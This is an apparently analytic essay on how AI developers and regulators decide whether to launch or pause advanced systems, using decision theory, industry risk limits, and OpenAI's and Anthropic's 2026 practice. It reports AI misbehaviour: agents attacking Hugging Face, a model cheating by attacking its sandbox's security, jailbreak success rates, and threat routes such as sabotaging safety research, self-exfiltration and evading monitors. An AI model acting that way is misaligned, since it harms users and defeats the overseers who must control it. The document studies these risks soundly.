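| Expected value | Picks the highest average result | Launch now |
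| Maximin | Picks the option whose worst result is least bad | Never launch |
| Minimax regret | Picks the option that can fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight | Wait |
| Weak precaution | Takes cost-effective precautions without demanding proof of danger | Launch now or wait |
| Strong precaution | Does nothing that might cause grave, irreversible harm until someone proves it safe | Never launch, or no option at all |
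| Risk ceiling of 5 percent | Launches only if the catastrophe probability is at most 5 percent | Wait |

The best defence of expected value is that it uses everything the owner knows, including how likely each outcome is. The usual objection is that the owner may not know those chances well enough. Here, the owner should wait if the chance of a fixable flaw is 11 percent instead of 6 and the chance that the system is already safe is 85 percent, but nobody can estimate such chances that finely for a new kind of system.

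### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin needs no probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls gave its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he limited it to unusual circumstances in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and could hardly accept the outcomes that other choices could lead to. A launch plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether people care little about the gains depends on what they want from AI. Someone who is already comfortable may not care much about becoming richer, but a patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a cure.

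The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. The owner in the example would refuse to launch even if the chance of any flaw were one in a billion. Maximin also gives no guidance when every option has the same worst case. If a pandemic could destroy humanity in a world without the system, never launching could also end at −80, and maximin would give the owner no reason to prefer it.

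Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

| | Already safe | Fixable flaw | Hidden flaw | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Wait, then launch | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Never launch | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, which makes it an attractive compromise for an owner who has no probabilities but cares about both kinds of mistake. However, minimax regret also ignores how likely each mistake is, so it can recommend reckless launches. By Bostrom's figures, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a failed launch loses them 40 years and a missed success loses them 1,360. Minimax regret therefore favours launching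 even if catastrophe is 99.9 percent likely, while maximin would forbid the same launch even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

An option that the owner rejects can also change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the owner could dismantle the system for research, and doing so is worth 30 if the system has a hidden flaw and −20 otherwise. The largest regret of dismantling is 120, so the owner would not choose it. But the new option raises the regret of waiting to 110 if there is a hidden flaw, because dismantling would then have been best. Never launching still has a maximum regret of 100, so the owner switches to it.

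Minimax regret and maximin don't use probabilities, but they still depend on how the owner values the outcomes. If catastrophe is worth −400 instead of −80, minimax regret favours never launching, and maximin gives the same answer as before. With that value, expected value favours waiting, which scores 60.8, compared with 50 for launching now.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the weak precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because they lack full scientific certainty. An owner who follows this principle cannot dismiss the possible flaws just because nobody has proved they exist.

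The weak version is a sensible defence against a common excuse for inaction, but it doesn't settle the choice in the example, because the owner still has to decide whether nine years of work is cost-effective. Critics therefore complain that it adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. This is reasonable when a developer knows the system better than anyone else and profits from launching it. A launch is also usually harder to reverse than a pause. In the example, the strong version rules out launching both now and after the work, because a hidden flaw could cause a catastrophe either way.

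Waiting can also cause grave, irreversible harm, including the deaths that a launch would have prevented. If nobody can prove that waiting is safe, the strong principle forbids waiting as well as launching. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this objection.

A defender of the principle can limit it to the worst harms, such as human extinction, and to dangers that are more than remote. It might then allow a short wait but rule out a launch. But someone has to decide how likely a danger must be before it counts, and choosing a figure turns the principle into a risk ceiling.

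Unlike maximin, a ceiling accounts for how likely a catastrophe is, and it does not require anyone to put a value on the benefits of a launch. The main objection is that benefits should matter. A 5 percent ceiling would allow a nearly useless system with a risk of 4.9 percent and forbid one with a risk of 5.1 percent that could cure most diseases. The decision also depends entirely on where the ceiling is set. In the example, a ceiling of 15 percent would allow an immediate launch, and one of 1 percent would forbid the launch even after nine years of work.

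### How other industries set their limits

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have used risk limits for decades. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped create the first formal methods for analysing such risks, and he also thought that the risk people accept cannot be separated from how they perceive it.

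*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of fixed risk limits in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

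Between two such limits, regulators often require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which an operator can stop as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit.

In the launch example, the nine years of work have an expected loss of 18 units, because there is a 90 percent chance that the system was already safe and the delay lost 20 units for nothing. The expected gain is 9.6 units, from a 6 percent chance of turning −80 into 80. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner launches now. But the owner has to wait if a regulator treats a loss as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the gain. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it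 for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

A limit also has to specify which harms it covers, where and over what period. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. For nuclear plants, US regulators consider people within one mile when limiting the risk to individuals, and people within 50 miles when limiting the risk to society. AI companies serve customers worldwide, so a limit for AI may need to cover harm anywhere.

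Regulators set risk limits in three main ways. Some look at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Others look at comparable industries, as US nuclear regulators did with coal power. A few do a full cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk to one in a million a year.

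The limit on the yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Limits that vary this much are a poor guide to the right limit for a disaster that could kill everyone.

Applying the usual limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, would nearly rule out a launch. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying in it would equal the probability of the catastrophe, so the same limit would apply to human extinction. No safety argument for advanced AI is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

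A cost-benefit analysis would have to measure the benefits. Maritime regulators took their acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as advances in basic science. If a regulator measured the benefits more fully, the limit would come from an expected-value calculation. The limit would still be useful as a public commitment, because the developer could not decide after seeing its test results that the risk it had found was acceptable.

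### Limits for AI

AI developers and governments mostly use simpler measures than risk. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra precautions, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, but neither measure shows directly how likely harm is.

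Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on the risk they will accept, use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable. This avoids false precision, but allows a company to launch even when its own risk estimate is above its limit.

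Many existing thresholds lack numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the maximum risk they accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

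In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the harm from AI misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 1 percent succeed and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI system raises the number of attacks to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which AI adds $200 million. A regulator that limits added harm to $100 million a year would block a public release. But if restricting access to trusted users cut the added harm to 30 percent of that $200 million, or $60 million, the developer could release the system to them.

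The inputs are much less certain than this example suggests. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their values for attack numbers and success rates as illustrative. They propose no limit for biological weapons because they find too little evidence to set one.

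Expected harm is also a poor measure for the largest disasters. A one in a thousand chance of $200 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $200 million, though society could absorb the smaller loss much more easily. Regulators in other industries therefore often set stricter probability limits for accidents that would kill more people.

Some proposals specify how severe a harm must be but not how likely. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to harm on that scale, so officials would still have to decide how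 high a chance to allow.

Developers often count only marginal risk, the amount their system adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' systems, every company can stay within its limit while the total risk keeps rising. Ten releases that each added 0.5 percentage points of risk would all meet a limit of 1 point, but together they would add 5 points.

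A company that set its own limit could also choose one that its system already met. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want academics and civil society involved as well.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most specific proposal for a ceiling on existential risk. It describes four ways the US government could slow development of the most advanced AI, starting with the easiest to enforce.

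| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | It is only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows companies by the same amount whether or not their work is dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must recognise which uses count as AI research |
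| Risk ceiling | Each company may create less than 1% existential risk a month | Someone must estimate the risk |

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the safety research. Companies would then have little reason to disguise other work as safety research, because competitors would get the results for free.

It presents the ceiling as the best option if governments can carry it out well. A company could meet the ceiling by slowing down, but also by choosing a safer design, monitoring its systems more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved. It could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. Under a fixed limit on computing power, it would have much less reason to do any of these things.

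Outside assessors would have the same access as employees and would estimate the risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to lower their estimates. It also warns that a hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a company, which would be harder to do with a uniform limit on computing power.

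The 1 percent figure is an example, based on a scenario in which careful regulation cuts the probability of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing this hazard among three companies over 18 months gives each just under 1 percent a month. If development took 30 months, each company would average under 0.6 percent a month.

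The figure therefore reflects what the AI Futures Project thinks the US could achieve without losing its lead, and does not show that people should accept that much risk. A total risk of 40 percent is more than twice the 18.6 percent launch threshold for people now alive in the earlier example, and more than 40 times the 0.9 percent threshold for humanity's survival. Supporters can reply that a rule that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent is worth having even if 40 percent is intolerable.

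The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its risk limit of 1% a month is enormously high by aviation standards. It equals about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A strict limit on risk may require a long delay, but a country with rivals can delay only for a limited time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly hazard and a maximum delay. He assumes each stage of development can arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

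In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge lowers the hazard from every later system by the same proportion. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, so both promises must hold at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

Gan sets the productivity of safety research in his scenario so that a 12-month pause accounts for the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent. At that productivity, a month of research using 5 percent of the company's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. His ceiling totals 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each.

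Without safety research, merely operating the final system in the scenario would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the 17.2 months of work would take all 30. At any lower productivity, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. A regulator who thinks productivity might be only half the fitted value therefore cannot guarantee both.

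A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the system. Gan finds that a plan he calls learn-then-replay works at 0.69. For the first year, the company stops making AI more capable and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late.

The plan works because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then repeat the original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The plan needs productivity above 0.57 mainly because moving to the final system adds as much hazard as operating it, so researchers have to halve the total hazard once more. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

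At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75 percent probability even at the higher, fitted productivity, and would be more dangerous at 0.69. In exchange for the added safety, customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted one, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning would also leave a risk of about 8 percent, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

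These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, not from data. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, with the same ceiling and equally productive research, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. If full-speed development took 36 months, the two figures would be 0.50 and 0.59. Learn-then-replay also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful for later systems. If half of it became useless, the plan would need research to be more productive than the fitted value.

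The best time for a pause depends on the same assumption. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If later systems made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to start the pause would be after about nine months. This partly supports Bostrom's advice to pause once the real system exists, although a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

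A monthly ceiling on risk may allow a large total risk even if it is never exceeded. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would produce a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. At half the fitted productivity, a simple rule that slows the company when it reaches the ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the total risk by 6.6 percentage points compared with full speed, because dangerous systems stay in operation for longer. A limit on cumulative hazard would avoid this. For example, a limit of 0.105 would keep the probability of catastrophe to 10 percent, however long development took.

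### Which uncertainty should a rule absorb?

Under a risk ceiling, the delay lasts until the risk falls to a set limit, whereas the risk left after a fixed pause depends on how much safety research achieves. In Gan's scenario, the 12-month pause at the start leaves a 15 percent risk if safety research is as productive as the fitted value. If safety research achieved nothing, the same pause would leave a risk of about 76 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

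The table uses the earlier model of a single launch to compare a fixed limit on risk with choosing by expected value. The risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate nobody knows in advance. Each entry gives the wait before launch and the probability of catastrophe if the system is launched then.

| Yearly fall in risk | Ceiling of 5% | Fixed wait | Best for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
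| 5% | 45 years, 5% | 10 years, 30% | 8.8 years, 32% |
| 10% | 22 years, 5% | 10 years, 17% | 9.4 years, 19% |
| 20% | 10 years, 5% | 10 years, 5% | 7.3 years, 10% |

If the owner maximizes expected value, both the wait and the risk depend on the rate of progress. To calculate the best wait, the owner needs to know that rate, how quickly people die without the system, and how long people would live if they had it. An owner with a fixed limit on risk needs only a reliable estimate of the current risk, and one with a fixed wait needs only to track how much time has passed.

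The ceiling and expected value differ most when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, waiting 45 years to meet the ceiling gives people now alive about 460 more years on average, compared with 700 if the owner launches immediately and 774 if the owner waits 8.8 years. But with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 91 percent chance of survival under the ceiling, compared with 68 percent if the owner waits 8.8 years. A low ceiling therefore favours future generations, even if the people who set it don't discuss them.

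Rivals may not allow a 45-year wait, or even a two-year one. A regulator that promises both a risk ceiling and a deadline should decide in advance which one to relax if safety research is too slow to meet both. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US could raise its ceiling if China sped up. That would give developers a reason to exaggerate China's progress as well as to understate the risk from their own systems.

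## How have AI developers decided in practice?

AI developers' written rules rely mainly on capability thresholds rather than on an estimated probability of catastrophe. A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a system has it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies also set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards are too weak for the risk.

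### Dangerous abilities and dangerous launches

Critical is one of the levels for hacking ability in OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a system reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

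At this level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra was the first system it placed there, and its test for releasing Astra was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This test limits the acceptable risk but doesn't give the limit as a number. OpenAI also left benefits out of the test when applying it to Astra, although it says elsewhere in the announcement that it wants to help people defend their software.

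*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, describes the internal bodies that review these decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. When a Google DeepMind system reaches one of the company's "alert thresholds", bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

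A system above a capability threshold can be safer to launch than one below it, because the risk also depends on the safeguards. Suppose a weaker system would have a 2 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe without safeguards, and its safeguards would fail half the time, so the overall chance is 1 percent. If a stronger system would have a 10 percent chance without safeguards, but its safeguards would fail only one time in twenty, the overall chance is 0.5 percent.

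Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's rule on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced teams make such weapons. In May, it changed the rule to cover only AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. By August, it thought its models might significantly help such teams but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

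Anthropic says the new wording more accurately describes the danger it is worried about. That may be true, since "significantly help" could cover almost any good reference tool. But a threshold is less reassuring to outsiders if the developer can rewrite it when its systems get close.

### What Anthropic promises about its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more explicit about both benefits and competitors. Under the July version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, and why. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

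Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ended that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

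Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mostly involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
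| All that have one, or soon will, can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could also afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Some have one, or soon will, without a strong safety argument | Nothing about delay |

The three commitments don't cover the case in the last row, which may be the most likely one. Bostrom thought any developer's lead was only a few months, and Anthropic would need clear evidence to conclude that nobody was close behind. It would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor before the second commitment applied. If it didn't know how careful a rival was, neither commitment would bind it.

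Anthropic's reason for this gap resembles the earlier example of an impatient rival, where launching first made sense only because the developer thought its own system was safer. Developers have an interest in believing this and can easily be wrong.

Anthropic's policy places a partial check on the argument that other companies' systems make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk relatively small. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about how its precautions compare with its competitors'.

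For its most advanced systems, Anthropic relies partly on a public list of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says missing these goals would reflect poorly on the company but does not treat them as hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, so the policy permits much more caution than it requires.

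Anthropic thinks it would be best for outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are good enough, perhaps under national laws, but that could take a long time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. If governments take years to write rules, a pause of a few weeks might improve a particular system but would do little to help governments catch up.

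### How OpenAI cleared Astra for release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but was safe enough to release. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards during those 25 days, which made it more willing to launch Astra even though it was now surer that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

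There was strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. It scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

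One successful attack is enough to show that a system can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that the system won't do it or that no user can make it do it. The evidence for Astra's safety was weaker for this reason.

In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, almost five times lower. This improvement would cancel out if each successful request to Astra enabled five times as much harm. If a user's attempts were independent, ten attempts on Astra would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also has other protections, including classifiers that look for misuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so these figures are not the chance of a successful attack.

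OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat on their own initiative. It gave them very difficult or impossible hacking exercises that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the number of tests limits how low a rate the result can establish. No attempts in 100 independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 percent, even if Astra behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

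OpenAI does not say in its announcement what refusal rate, or how many attempts to cheat, would have stopped the release, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra passed comfortably or narrowly.

The delay changed the terms of the launch. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then open them to more people who defend computer systems. This lets most users benefit sooner while the developer keeps learning about the most dangerous abilities.

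Restricting access does less to reduce the risk that a system acts against its instructions, because that could happen with any customer. OpenAI therefore added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. It expected false alarms, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the monitors might interrupt long tasks or work unrelated to security. In effect, OpenAI chose to launch sooner and accept more interruptions for users instead of waiting until the safeguards made fewer mistakes.

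### Two pauses in training

In its other main decision that summer, OpenAI restricted training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped its advanced models from working on research computers in any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and the early evidence about Astra.

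To make training safer, OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. To get a better risk estimate, it wanted to do smaller training runs and tests before restarting the largest run, so that it could see how models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

On 28 August it restarted the largest run because the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish a new estimate of the risk. Meeting the requirements shows that engineers completed the planned work. This is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how much danger remained.

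Monitoring continued after the pause, and OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. In the system it described in August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors found something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. A response within an hour may be fast enough to contain many ordinary security failures, but an agent capable of advanced hacking could do a lot of damage in that time.

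A pause can also delay safety research, since researchers need to run the models they study. OpenAI tried to reduce this delay by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. On 18 August, though, it had yet to move a significant number of Astra tasks.

Anthropic did not have to cite a threshold to justify the six-week pause it announced in November, because its policy, at least in the July version, allowed it to pause for other reasons.

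OpenAI made the restart of its largest run depend on completing particular work, whereas Anthropic initially chose a date in January. OpenAI's approach is safer if the work takes longer than expected, provided the required work covers the main dangers. Outsiders can check Anthropic's date more easily, though not Amodei's vague condition for waiting longer.

### The model Anthropic kept for itself

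A developer can also decide not to release a system. Anthropic had no plan in August 2026 to release an internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. The company was not slowing its development work more generally.

It is hard to tell whether safety was the reason for keeping Model 2 internal. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster. Only the second explanation would clearly mean that the developer judged the risk to the public too high. A company may also keep a model internal because it isn't worth selling.

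A company can still use a model internally while withholding it from customers. Anthropic's August risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and at least six could happen inside Anthropic. For example, the model could sabotage safety research, hide harmful code for a later model to use, or copy itself to outside computers. For these risks, the decision to use a model internally may matter as much as the decision to sell it.

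Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an internal model if the company finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's rules for complying with Californian and European law. These rules apply mainly to systems OpenAI has released, and extend to internal use only in some cases, when a system might get around human oversight.

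### What does "very low" mean?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an overall probability that a launch would cause a catastrophe, or a numerical comparison of the expected benefits and harms. Anthropic comes closer, because it rates each main danger and says whether it thinks the benefits justify the total risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic concludes from these ratings that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cites is that continuing keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. Bostrom's calculation counts a quite different benefit, the lives that a successful launch saves directly.

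Counting Anthropic's influence as a benefit is reasonable if the company makes other developers safer. But this benefit is difficult to measure, and Anthropic's own employees estimate it. The argument could also support almost any release, since a company that stops releasing good models will usually lose influence.

According to the report, Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority partly because it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. That is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the starting probability. A 50 percent increase would raise a probability of 10 percent to 15 percent, but a probability of 0.1 percent to only 0.15 percent.

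The August report came closer to a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic first separates deliberately planted misalignment from misalignment that arises by itself. It also separates the eight routes to disaster it lists from any it has missed. For the listed routes, it considers misalignment it has already seen, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The expected harm from each is the product of several terms, roughly how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do and how likely the safeguards are to miss it.

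Anthropic gives these terms ratings instead of numbers. For hidden misalignment that affects behaviour generally, it calls the chance that the problem exists "very low" and the chance that the safeguards would miss it only "somewhat low". One reader might take these words to mean 0.1 percent and 10 percent, and another 2 percent and 50 percent. If the misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the first reader gets a risk of 0.01 percent and the second gets 1 percent. Both readings are plausible, but the second puts the risk above the earlier 0.9 percent launch threshold for humanity's survival.

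Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading Anthropic's oversight. If that claim is true, the lack of evidence of hidden misalignment is reassuring. If it is false, several of the low ratings lose much of their support at the same time, so multiplying the terms as if they were independent would understate the total.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, using some material that Anthropic had not published. It found significant problems in the overall argument and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. Readers who had relied on the argument should then have put more weight on the possibility that it was wrong, although the review did not show that the risk was high.

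The review came too late to affect Anthropic's February decision, although it could still improve later ones. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board and the Trust consider a risk report, but its policy does not yet require this. The policy also does not require an outside review of every report. The Trust can ask for one, but Zvi notes that it did not for the August report.

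Meanwhile, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents during hacking tests. In its own review, Anthropic judged that the models had acted wrongly but only within a narrow scope, because they were still trying to solve their assigned exercises. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research at "low", up from "very low" in February.

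Anthropic responded honestly to bad news by raising the ratings. However, the policy does not specify what Anthropic must do when a rating rises from "very low" to "low", or which rating would be too high for a launch. If a company set a numerical limit, outsiders would know when the company had crossed it, even if the limit was a bad one.

### What can a short pause reveal?

Developers haven't published their probabilities, and these are hard to infer from what they do. A company that pauses for six weeks presumably thinks the delay is worthwhile, but very different beliefs about the risk could justify the same pause.

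Suppose the next system were the superintelligence in Bostrom's model. At the model's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, people now alive would lose about 0.3 percent of the value of a successful launch if it were delayed six weeks. If six weeks of concentrated work would halve the probability of catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile at any starting risk above about 0.6 percent. If safety work removed only 10 percent of the risk each year, the starting risk would have to be above 18.6 percent. Anthropic's decision to pause therefore does not show whether its leaders think the danger is small and easy to reduce or large and hard to reduce.

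If the background risk to humanity's survival is 0.1 percent a year, a six-week delay would add only about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which almost any useful safety work would justify. A refusal to pause for even six weeks would therefore be more informative than a decision to pause. It would suggest that the developer expected very little from the work, feared a rival or cared about costs that are not in the model, such as lost revenue.

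The reason a developer ends a pause can be just as unclear. OpenAI may have restarted its largest training run because the remaining risk was small, or because it had finished the most useful work and expected further delay to achieve little. In Bostrom's multiphase model, too, some pauses end only because safety progress slows. An outsider would need the developer's risk estimates from before and after the pause, and its forecast of what another month of work would achieve, to tell these cases apart.
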